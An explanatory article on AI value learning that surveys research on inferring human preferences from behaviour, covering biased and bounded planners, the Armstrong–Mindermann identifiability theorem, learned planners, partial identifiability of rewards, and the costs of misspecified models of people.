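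This standard helps catch methods that make obvious mistakes, such as concluding that the smoker doesn't want to quit. It also shows which explanations a model has left out, because people will suggest them. But a model that shares people's mistakes will score well too. In a talk on the paper, Evans and colleagues described the long-term aim as helping people with high-stakes decisions in novel circumstances, and there is little reason to think that untrained observers can reliably judge what someone would want in such cases.

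The obvious alternatives also have problems. Researchers could test how well the model predicts what people do next, but a model could predict the smoker's habit very well and still miss the wish to quit. They could ask people what they prefer, but people often can't put their preferences into numbers. For example, a good driver can't say how many extra minutes a smoother ride is worth. Evans and colleagues said future work should prioritize finding a better standard and applying the method to more realistic situations.

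An assistant could also use its inferences to advise the person. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, by De Peuter and Kaski, takes this approach with people who can't write down their reward function. The assistant has to allow for the person's biases when it works out what they want, but the person still makes the decision. A wrong guess about their values then does less harm because they can reject the advice, although their biases may also lead them to reject good advice.

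### Limited planners

A computer would never have Alice's problem, since it is trivial to program an agent that sticks to its plans. Other failings affect any agent with limited time and memory. The textbook calls the first kind "biases" and the second kind "bounds", but describes the line between them as blurry.

In *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), Evans and colleagues applied joint inference to several failings, including procrastination. In one example, a hiker named John can climb a short peak or a taller, more spectacular one with a small risk of disaster. John knows the risk, but he judges the climb by imagining it several times and averaging the results. If the risk is 1% and he imagines ten climbs, there is about a 90% chance that none of them includes the disaster, in which case he plans as if it couldn't happen.

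Now John heads for the tall peak. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 units, a 1% risk is an expected loss of 10, so an observer who takes him for a perfect planner will infer that he values the view about 10 units more than the view from the short peak. An observer who allows for a small N could instead explain the choice by supposing that John never thought of the disaster. An AI that acted on John's behalf and made the first inference would conclude that he is happy to trade safety for scenery, and might book him a more dangerous trip.

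Two more of the models describe short-sighted agents. A reward-myopic agent ignores all rewards beyond some number of steps. An update-myopic agent counts later rewards but ignores the possibility of learning anything after a cutoff. *agentmodels.org* illustrates the second with someone looking for dinner in a foreign city. The diner knows that restaurant A is worth 3 and that, of two neighbouring restaurants further away, one is worth 5 and the other 0. A look through the window would show which is which. The best plan is to walk over and look, which gets the diner 5, less a little for the walk. But an update-myopic diner with a short cutoff assumes they will have to choose between the two blindly, values that at 2.5, and settles for A.

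The textbook's example of reward myopia shows how much an observer's conclusions about an agent can depend on how they assume the agent plans. The agent chooses repeatedly between two options. The first always gives chocolate. The second gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that it gives nothing. Champagne has a utility of 20. The agent takes the chocolate, and the observer has to infer how much the agent likes it.

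Suppose there are T rounds and chocolate is worth c, which is less than 20. Trying the second option first has an expected value of 0.3 × 20 × T + 0.7 × c × (T − 1), because an agent who finds nothing there can go back to chocolate for the remaining rounds. Staying with chocolate is worth cT. An optimal agent therefore stays only if

c > 6T / (0.3T + 0.7)

With two rounds, an agent who plans perfectly will take the chocolate only if it is worth more than 9.2. With ten rounds, the threshold rises to 16.2, because there is more time to benefit from a discovery. But an agent who thinks only about the current round will take the chocolate whenever it is worth more than 6, however many rounds are left. An observer who is sure that the agent plans perfectly will therefore infer that it loves chocolate, when it may have failed to look ahead. Under the textbook's broader model, which allows for both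 kinds of agent, the estimated value of chocolate rises less as the number of rounds grows.

All of this code runs in a browser, and in the exercises readers change the agents and see what happens to the inferences. This still works well as a way to teach the method. In the later chapters the agent has a sixth component, the cutoff, and the examples remain about as small as the ones above.

### People who replan and fail

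In the models so far, the observer has to solve the agent's whole planning problem for each hypothesis, which is a lot of work. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) noted that people make part of a plan, carry it out and think again, rather than solving the whole problem first, and that they sometimes get stuck.

Their simulated person starts with a goal g and a random budget, which is the number of situations they will consider before acting. They search for a path with a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm that adds the cost of getting to a situation to an estimate of the distance still to go. Call that total f(s, g). The probability of exploring situation s next is

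P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

where γ sets how erratic the search is. This is the softmax rule again, applied to thinking instead of acting. When the budget runs out, the person follows the partial plan to the last situation the search selected. They plan again when they get there, or earlier if something unexpected happens.

The observer's algorithm is called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It keeps a collection of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After every observed move it does the following:

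1. It extends any plan that has run out, by running the simulated person's search a little further.
2. It reweights each guess by how well it predicted what happened.
3. If a few guesses have most of the weight, it drops the unlikely ones and proposes replacements, either with a new goal or with a plan revised from the point where it went wrong.

Most guesses need no new planning at any given moment, which keeps the cost down.

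One test world is a maze in which each key opens one door and then disappears. In one run, a player who wants a blue gem picks up one key and sets off, then realizes that a second door is in the way and turns back for another key. The algorithm at first favours a yellow gem, but switches to the blue one when the player turns back. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for comparison, kept favouring the yellow gem. It treats mistakes as random errors in individual actions, so it can only explain several backward moves towards the wrong gem as several separate errors. In another run, the player uses up a key to get closer to the blue gem and can then never reach it, but the algorithm still infers that the player wanted it.

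In a pilot study, eight people judged the player's goal in ten such runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. The new algorithm's inferences correlated with their average judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. With only eight judges, the result is suggestive at best.

The larger tests used runs where the true goal was known, so they didn't rely on human opinion. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given three quarters of a run. The last column is for a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that couldn't be used in practice, because it was given the runs in advance to concentrate its planning on the situations that would come up.

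| Test world | Goals | States | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | about 10⁵ | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning scored highest in the smallest world and did badly in the others. In the gem maze, with 3 possible goals, and the intrusion task, with 20, its scores matched random guessing because its planning computation never converged. It was also slow, averaging 154 seconds per step in the maze against 0.86 for the new algorithm. These results therefore mostly reflect computational limits. When advance knowledge solved the planning problem, the older model of the person caught up and was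 slightly ahead by this stage of the run. The replanning model did better early on. A quarter of the way through the maze runs, it was right 74% of the time, against 44% for the older model with advance knowledge.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the inefficient runs with their own model of the person, which favours their algorithm. To check for this, they also tested the algorithm on other kinds of players, including five people who produced 30 runs each. It identified the true goal in 79% of the human runs in the maze, slightly better than its results on simulated players, and in 73% of those with the blocks, which is clearly worse. With only five people, this is modest evidence that a hand-written model of planning can work on real human behaviour, at least in a puzzle.

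But the players in these puzzles don't have false beliefs about the maze or change their minds about which gem they want. The algorithm also picks a goal from a list, whereas Evans and colleagues tried to find out how much a person values each option. Later versions of inverse planning also draw on what people say.

### The cost of exact inference

Evans and colleagues could compute their posterior exactly because they kept the problem small. They replaced each continuous quantity, such as the discount rate or the value of a donut, with a short list of possible values, and the software tried every combination. Suppose six quantities have ten possible values each: the agent's utility for each of three restaurants, k, α, and the agent's belief about whether one shop is open. That makes a million combinations, or three million with the three types of agent, and the software has to solve a planning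 problem for each. Each additional restaurant multiplies the total by ten.

Each planning problem also takes a lot of computation. An agent that chooses among three moves at each of 20 steps has about 3.5 billion possible sequences of moves. But if the agent is walking along a line, those sequences lead to only 41 different positions, so a program that caches its results has to solve only a few hundred combinations of position and time. *agentmodels.org* uses caching throughout.

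False beliefs were half the reason for building these models, but including them makes the models hard to scale. When the agent is uncertain about the world, the program has to track what the agent believes as well as where they are. Ten restaurants that may each be open or shut give 1,024 possible worlds, and 50 give about 10¹⁵. The agent's beliefs assign a probability to each of those worlds and change with everything the agent sees. According to the textbook, the time needed to plan optimally under uncertainty grows exponentially or worse with the size of the problem.

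Sequential Inverse Plan Search avoids part of this by approximating the answer. It handled a world with 10³⁰ states using only ten guesses per goal. But somebody first had to write out the rules of the world and the 20 possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the goals people pursue are "easily infinite".

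## Why choices alone do not reveal preferences

In his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must use these to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought even this "easy" version of the problem was wide open.

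An observer with the table can perfectly predict what the smoker from the last section will do. He will light a cigarette at eight, and if a friend asks, he will say that he wants to quit. But the table doesn't show which of these actions are mistakes.

An AI that only has to drive as well as an expert can copy the expert, so it doesn't need a model of the expert's errors. An AI that helps a smoker has to do something he isn't already doing, so it needs to know which parts of his behaviour to keep and which to treat as errors. For this reason Christiano calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair".

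Better prediction doesn't supply a model of people's errors. Two models can make identical predictions about everything a smoker will do, and so be equally accurate, even if only one of them classifies smoking as a mistake. Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model "will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Researchers could write down people's errors by hand, but he expects that to be about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour. He thinks inferring preferences from behaviour works in narrow domains, such as driving from A to B, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

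### One smoker, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a theorem. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which is a function that takes in a reward function and gives back a policy. All of the person's skills, biases and bad habits belong to the planner. If π is the person's policy, then

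p(R) = π

The observer knows π exactly and wants to find R.

If p can be anything, so can R. Take a reward function that gives the smoker a point for every teaspoon he owns, and a planner that produces his actual behaviour whatever reward function it gets. Together they predict everything he does. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

which has no value until somebody supplies P(p), a prior over planners. The softmax rule amounts to such a prior, with all the probability on one family of planners. The 2016 model of Alice and Beth allowed a few more types, and could infer their preferences because teaspoon planners weren't on the list.

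The obvious general-purpose prior is Occam's razor, which makes simpler hypotheses more probable. This often works in machine learning. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, for example, and a preference for simple curves narrows them down. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces them both. The argument goes as follows:

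1. Start with the true pair, p and R. A short program can apply p to R and get π, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the true pair.
2. Another short program can turn π into a "degenerate" pair, which reproduces the behaviour but is useless as an account of what the person wants.
3. The degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the true one.

One degenerate pair consists of a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward and a made-up reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else. Another consists of a planner that produces the person's policy π whatever the reward, and a reward of zero. Any pair can also be reversed. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then the two minus signs cancel and −p(−R) = p(R), so the reversed pair produces the same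 behavior.

Suppose the smoker really wants to be healthy, and smokes because he gives in to cravings. All four explanations in the table predict the same behaviour.

| Explanation | What he wants | How he plans | What an AI would do if it maximized this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pair | To be healthy | Well, except when he has a craving | Help him quit |
| Rational planner, made-up reward | To smoke whenever he smokes, and to say "I want to quit" whenever he says it | Perfectly | Keep him smoking and saying that he wants to quit |
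| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | He would do the same whatever he wanted | Anything at all |
| Reversed planner, reversed reward | To ruin his health | Against his own interests, except when he has a craving | Help him ruin his health |

His statement that he wants to quit doesn't help us choose between the explanations in the table. The statement is itself part of his behaviour, and every explanation predicts it.

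The smoker's other choices, such as wearing a seat belt, don't prove that he wants to live. The researcher Rohin Shah discussed a similar case, with cake instead of cigarettes, in a 2020 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast. An observer who assumes that people plan perfectly, Shah said, could conclude that they don't want to die in violent accidents but don't mind dying of whatever cake causes. One can always add another distinction like this, and the made-up reward function does so for every situation. Watching a person in enough different environments removes some other kinds of ambiguity, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it need not remove this kind.

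Since the explanations all predict the same behaviour, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the true pair takes 100 bits more than the made-up one, the observer starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 against the true pair, and observing more behaviour doesn't change them.

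Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the true pair is much longer. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A true account of the person would have to specify how much of each price is due to this bias, and why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The behaviour doesn't settle such questions, and people's own judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person.

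The argument is persuasive, but without it the theorem only limits how many bits longer the degenerate pairs can be than the true pair. If they were even ten bits longer, a simplicity prior would favour the true pair by about 1,000 to 1. Such a prior might also favour the true pair over the reversed one, if the two minus signs add a few bits. The number of bits also depends on the programming language, and there is no settled way to choose one.

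Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalizing slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Insisting on a simple reward or a simple planner doesn't help either, since zero is the simplest reward and picking the highest immediate reward is a very simple way to plan. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex also fails, because an observer could explain weekday choices with the indifferent planner and weekend choices with the made-up reward.

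A commenter called Veedrac objected that reversing the signs in a formula doesn't show that a physical person could equally well be pursuing health competently or illness incompetently. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong replied that preferences are an interpretation people instinctively apply to each other, not a fact about the person. He wrote that an AI could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and that it "would not be wrong." This is hard to accept about someone in agony. But if Veedrac is right and the smoker's preferences are a physical fact about him, an observer may have to look inside his head to find them.

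### Assumptions added by hand

People often agree when they judge each other's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. Giving an AI a prior over preferences doesn't remove the need for them. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* points out that the AI also needs a rule connecting preferences to behaviour, and that a joint prior over preferences and such rules is essentially the same thing as the normative assumptions.

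*Normative assumptions* made an early proposal to treat expressions of regret as informative. If the smoker says he wishes he hadn't smoked, that counts as evidence that smoking was a mistake. This assumption rules out the explanation that he simply enjoys saying so. But he might say it to please his doctor, and a later post in the series acknowledges that people lie and have biased opinions about themselves.

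*Humans interpreting humans* suggests using people's shared models of one another to interpret what they do. Almost everyone would agree that a person who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. But people don't agree on every case. *Three anchorings* describes three situations in which one detail changes the price of chocolate. The effect is clearly a bias when the detail is a number and clearly a preference when it is the taste, but debatable when it is an attitude. The price could change by the same amount in all three, so an AI could not tell bias from preference by the prices alone.

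Armstrong combined these ideas in a research agenda, which he discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2019. The AI would first identify a person's "partial preferences", the comparisons they make in their mental models, such as between life with and without cigarettes. It would then combine these into one utility function, taking into account how strongly the person holds each preference and their preferences about their preferences. For example, a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes would reduce the weight given to his craving.

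This avoids the theorem, which is only about behaviour, but it does so by assuming that preferences are in mental models. Armstrong thought identifying them was the more important part of the project. He thought contradictions between preferences were relatively easy to deal with, and that situations people have never considered were harder, because people may have no preferences about them. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences. This illustrates how the pieces fit together, but the agent's preferences are given, so it doesn't test whether an AI could find them in a brain.

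Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show what we could learn by looking at how a person makes a choice. A player with a strong hand has to call or fold, and she calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want her opponent to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The action is the same and the rewards are opposites, but the calculations differ, so someone who could read her algorithm could tell which she wanted. They would first have to know which parts of it represented the cards and which represented her opponent's confidence, and that is much harder with a brain than with a program whose variables have helpful names.

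### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried using weaker assumptions. They trained a neural network to serve as the planner, which turns a map and a reward function into a policy. Once the network had learned how a demonstrator plans, they could adjust the rewards until its policy matched the demonstrator's behavior.

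They assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude the reversed pair, so they tried two further assumptions. The first was that the observer knows the rewards in some of the tasks and can use them to learn the planner. The second was that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behavior.

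The simulated demonstrators were a perfect planner, a Naive and a Sophisticated discounter like Alice and Beth, a short-sighted planner, and two planners that overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. Each also had a version with softmax noise. They moved around random 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares, and each method got 8,000 demonstrations. When some rewards were known, 7,000 of the demonstrations came with their rewards, and the method had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

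The table gives the reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum and averaged over the six demonstrators of each kind.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume a perfect planner | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained to assume softmax choice | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
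| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Planner learned with neither assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planning formula instead of a network | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner mainly helped by doing about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions without the observer having to know which one that was. Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was small compared with the loss from using a network, which plans only approximately. That is true for demonstrators without noise, but for noisy ones the exact formula did much worse than either way of learning the planner.

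The version with neither assumption predicted the demonstrators' moves on new maps better than the other methods did. For the perfect planner, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version with a near-optimal start. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, and its score was the same for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that those rewards had little to do with what any of them wanted. Christiano described this situation, in which better prediction doesn't bring the observer closer to the person's goals.

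The experiment is only modest evidence about people. Shah told Filan that success in these grids depended mostly on finding the single best square. Real people may also have different biases in different tasks, and observers seldom know their rewards. Filan suggested making the rewards known by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much in expected utility. Even that assumes that people want to win and reason correctly about the odds.

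A good model of someone's biases can be worth building, because irrational choices sometimes reveal more than rational ones. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell which one is. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is.

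### Helping without the whole reward function

By 2020 Shah no longer expected that learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimizing it perfectly would work. He had more hope for assistants that start with a rough idea of what someone wants and keep checking it. An assistant asked to design a city might read about urban planning, survey the future residents and show its plans to the user. Inferring goals from demonstrations would be a small part of its work.

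An assistant can help the smoker without knowing how many cigarettes he would trade for a year of life. If he asks for a daily reminder of his plan to quit, it only has to judge that he would rather have the reminder than not. It still has to assume that requests usually show what people want, but this is a weak normative assumption, and he can cancel the reminder if it is wrong. This seems to me the best reply to the theorem for everyday tasks. It is less convincing for decisions that people can't easily reverse or whose results they can't judge, which are the decisions where they would most want an AI that is better at deciding than they are.

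### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Even if the observer knows exactly how the person plans, so that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem doesn't arise, several reward functions may still fit the evidence. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which ones, assuming unlimited data, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by

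γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives each state any number one likes and γ is the discount factor. It works like a refundable deposit. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 for a park and 0 everywhere else. Someone who walks into the park gets an extra 4.5. Leaving on the next step costs 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting, so the visit changes nothing overall. The observer therefore can't tell from people's walks whether they get a reward on entering the park and pay for it on leaving.

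Chance is another source of ambiguity. In the first section, going to the noodle shop was worth 1.8 because it gave a 60% chance of a meal worth 3. It would also be worth 1.8 to someone who got nothing from noodles and 4.5 from finding the shop shut, since 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change in rewards S′-redistribution. As long as the odds stay the same, an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell these two people apart, however many trips they make.

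| Unlimited data of this kind | Reward functions it can't tell apart |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions of a perfect planner | Any that make the same actions optimal |
| A softmax chooser's full policy | Those that differ by potential shaping or S′-redistribution |
| Softmax comparisons of whole courses of events | Those that differ by potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, or in rewards for events that can't be reached |
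| Softmax comparisons of fragments of any length | Those that differ only in rewards for impossible events |
| Error-free comparisons | At least those that differ by a positive scale factor, and sometimes many more |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. If someone picks noodles over a café meal 73% of the time and α is 1, the observer can infer that noodles are worth one unit more to them. If they pick noodles every time, the observer learns only that they prefer noodles. But this inference assumes that people make errors exactly as the softmax rule describes, and that they compare the total rewards of what they see. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives a reason they might not compare rewards this way. A person may do better to favour a longer route over a quick one near a cliff if an AI trained on the quick one would drive off the edge.

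Ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues show that this holds for most of these kinds of data if the AI only has to find the best policy in the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception. An AI that knows a diner prefers noodles to the café, and the café to a closed door, still can't tell whether the diner should risk the noodle shop. The café was the better bet when noodles were worth 3, but the noodle shop would be better if they were worth 4, and the diner's ranking is the same in both cases.

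The ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose the noodle shop starts opening 90% of the time. Going there is now worth 2.7 to the noodle lover, more than the café's 2, but only 0.45 to the lover of closed doors. An AI that had mistaken one diner for the other would have given perfect advice until the opening hours changed. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that where the chances of different outcomes have changed, rewards that fit the old data equally well can imply any values at all for the affected actions. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action, as they do here. Data from several environments can reduce the problem, since a few visits under the new opening hours would distinguish the two diners.

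In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied agents that discount the future non-exponentially, including hyperbolically. They found that, even in an unchanged environment, the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information about the reward function to identify the optimal policy. An observer could therefore know exactly how people like Alice and Beth discount, watch them forever, and still not know what would be best for them.

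## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

When several reward functions fit the evidence equally well, a careful observer can stay undecided between them. If the observer's model of the person is wrong, the evidence may instead make the observer confident in a single false answer. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true.

### Why more data doesn't help

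In a variation on the example of the two cafés, a diner prefers A by one unit but still goes to B 70% of the time out of habit, because she used to work next door. The observer has the same two hypotheses as before, with even prior odds and α = 1, and no hypothesis about habits. Each visit to A therefore still multiplies the odds that she prefers A by e, and each visit to B divides them by e. In 50 visits she goes to A about 15 times and to B about 35 times, so the natural logarithm of the odds ends up at about 15 − 35 = −20.

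| Visits | Typical split (A, B) | Log-odds that she prefers A | Probability the observer gives to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 3, 7 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 6, 14 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 50 | 15, 35 | −20 | about two in a billion |

Chance rarely prevents the observer's mistake, since the person would go to A more often than B in only about one in a thousand such runs of 50 visits. A strong prior only delays the mistake. An observer who started with million-to-one odds that she prefers A would typically think it more likely that she prefers B after about 35 visits.

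The general rule uses a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x))

Here q(x) is how often the person really makes choice x, and p(x) is how often they would make it if the hypothesis were true. As data accumulates, the posterior concentrates on whichever hypothesis has the smallest D, whether or not it is true. The same holds for models of the physical world. The softmax model predicts that a diner who prefers B will go there 73% of the time. The real rate is 70%, so D is only 0.002. For a diner who prefers A, the model predicts 27%, and D is 0.402. The average visit therefore moves the log-odds by the difference, 0.4, in the wrong direction. If the diner really did follow the softmax rule, the average visit would move them 0.46 in the right direction. So the observer becomes confident almost as quickly when the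 model is wrong as when it is right.

Checking the predictions would not reveal the error either. An observer who is sure that the diner prefers B expects about 37 visits to B out of 50 and sees 35. Estimating α from the data makes the fit even better, because a diner who prefers B and has an α of 0.85 goes there 70% of the time, which matches the observed rate. The obvious fix is to add a hypothesis about habit, but "prefers A, with a habit of going to B" and "prefers B" can then predict the same visits, which brings back the problem of identifiability.

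### Errors about actions, information and plans

Evans co-wrote one of the main critiques of his own approach. In 2017, a year after the model of Alice and Beth came out, he and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, described how misspecified models could mislead an AI that was learning human values. They still thought inverse reinforcement learning was promising, but they worried that the AI could be wrong about a person's abilities, knowledge or plans, and that training it to predict behaviour wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake.

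Suppose café A is up a flight of stairs and the diner uses a wheelchair. An observer who thinks she could go to either café will treat every visit to B as evidence that she dislikes A. Often it isn't clear what the actions are. Steinhardt and Evans imagine learning from a video of two pilots flying a plane, in which an important action may be a nudge of the controls or a nod. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, it isn't clear whether the blow is evidence about his values. Software that labels actions in video would build in an assumption about whether it is, and the inference can't correct that assumption later because the observer never sees the mental process that connects the pilot's values to the blow.

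An observer can just as easily be wrong about what information a person has, as in the earlier example of Beth and the closed noodle shop. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe in it, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may like its side effects. Standard models of limited information cover things a person hasn't seen, but they don't easily account for a person who remembers some strings of characters and forgets others. An observer using such a model might conclude that someone who keeps forgetting their password means to keep resetting it.

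The essay's most detailed example is about procrastination. Another Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or waits, which doesn't change it. If she works by the ninth day, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. The observer knows all this except R, which measures how much she cares about the paper.

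A perfectly rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or not at all, because she gains nothing by waiting. A hyperbolic discounter may wait until the deadline. Suppose k = 1, R = 2.5, and the reward arrives a day after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33. So she plans to work tomorrow, and she makes the same comparison every morning. The ninth day is the last on which she can work, and 0.25 is better than nothing, so she writes the paper.

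Steinhardt and Evans used two models to run Bayesian inference on a case where Alice waits eight days and works on the ninth. In the first, she is optimal apart from softmax noise of unknown size. In the second, she may also discount hyperbolically, by an unknown amount.

| Evidence so far | Noisy but otherwise optimal Alice | Alice who may discount hyperbolically |
|---|---|---|
| Six days of waiting | Observer is very confident that R is below 1, so the paper isn't worth the work to her | Observer is not confident that she doesn't care |
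| Work on the ninth day | Estimate of R jumps back to about where it started | Observer has never become confident that she doesn't care |

On day six, an assistant using the first model would have good reason to stop reminding Alice about a paper she badly wants to finish. The jump on the last day is little improvement, because the first model can fit the whole sequence only by supposing that she chooses almost at random. The observer therefore discards nine days of evidence and returns to the prior. With a longer deadline, the gap between the models would be larger.

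### Right on 99 days out of 100

Long-term plans are hard to recognize partly because the observer needs to follow one person for a long time, and internet services mostly record short snapshots of many different people. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to opinion polls that question different voters each time. If a candidate's support rises by two percentage points, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away from her. Similarly, if some people are studying tonight and others are relaxing, they may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan. Companies such as Google and Facebook do follow individuals for years, but mainly online, so their records may show a student reading course notes most evenings but not the exam and the internship that the reading was for.

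Even with complete records of a person's behavior, an observer who misunderstands the person's goal can predict that behavior better than one who understands it. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who understands the goal could predict all 100, but only with an accurate model of how the work leads to the goal. If small errors in that model lead to two wrong predictions, the second observer does worse than the first.

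The same thing can happen when the observer uses Bayes's rule. Suppose the false hypothesis, that the person enjoys the task, gives a 99% chance that they do it each day. Under that hypothesis, the whole record has a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. Suppose the correct hypothesis about the goal comes with a slightly rough model of daily life, and so gives a probability of 94% to what the person actually does each day. The record then has a probability of 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0021, and the evidence favours the false hypothesis by 1.8 to 1. If the daily figure is 90%, the evidence favours the false hypothesis by almost 140 to 1.

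The mistake becomes obvious when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the person will take it, while the observer expects them to carry on with the boring task. An AI acting on the false hypothesis might try to help by finding them more boring tasks.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this. Someone studying for an exam studies differently from someone studying for fun, so an observer who understands the goal should also predict the details better. They reply that similar expectations have failed before. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet in 2017 the language models that best predicted the next word mostly treated text as a sequence, and models with trees built in did worse. Trees matter mainly in uncommon sentences, so getting them right improves average accuracy only a little, and the same could be true of goals. One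 possible remedy is to focus on the predictions most closely tied to what a person wants, such as what happens on day 100, but somebody has to know which predictions those are.

In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Davey (2018) interviewed Evans about his project's progress. Evans gave the example of someone who has promised to clean the house but goes to a party instead, which could show a bias or "your value of living for the moment". He thought telling the two apart was, in general, difficult or even impossible. He said one of the project's findings was "realizing that this is very difficult, and understanding why it's difficult".

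### How much a wrong model costs

Other researchers measured the damage in simulations, where they knew the true reward function. *Human irrationality*, by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, covers the widest range of biases. They started from the Bellman equation, the expected-utility formula from the first section with discounting added and the best action chosen at every step. Then they changed one part at a time. Replacing the choice of the best action with a softmax gives a noisy planner, inflating the chances of good outcomes gives an optimist, and shrinking the discount factor gives a short-sighted person. Other changes produced people who feel losses more than gains, people who overestimate or underestimate how much control they have, and people who care mainly about the best moment of an experience.

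An observer watched simulated people in 20 small random worlds and computed the exact posterior over 64 possible reward functions. When the observer had the right model of the bias and saw 30 steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the person revealed more about their reward function than a perfectly rational person did. An optimist, like the one near the hole in the last section, revealed the most.

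A driving simulation shows the same effect with short-sighted people. A driver can merge between two cars or pass the car in front by going off the road, and the observer must infer which of four reward functions the driver has. The percentages below are geometric averages I calculated from the published scores.

| How far ahead the driver plans | Probability the observer gives to the true reward function |
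|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25% |

With four candidates, 25% is no better than guessing. The drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged regardless of what they wanted. The more short-sighted drivers left the road if they cared enough about speed, which revealed that preference.

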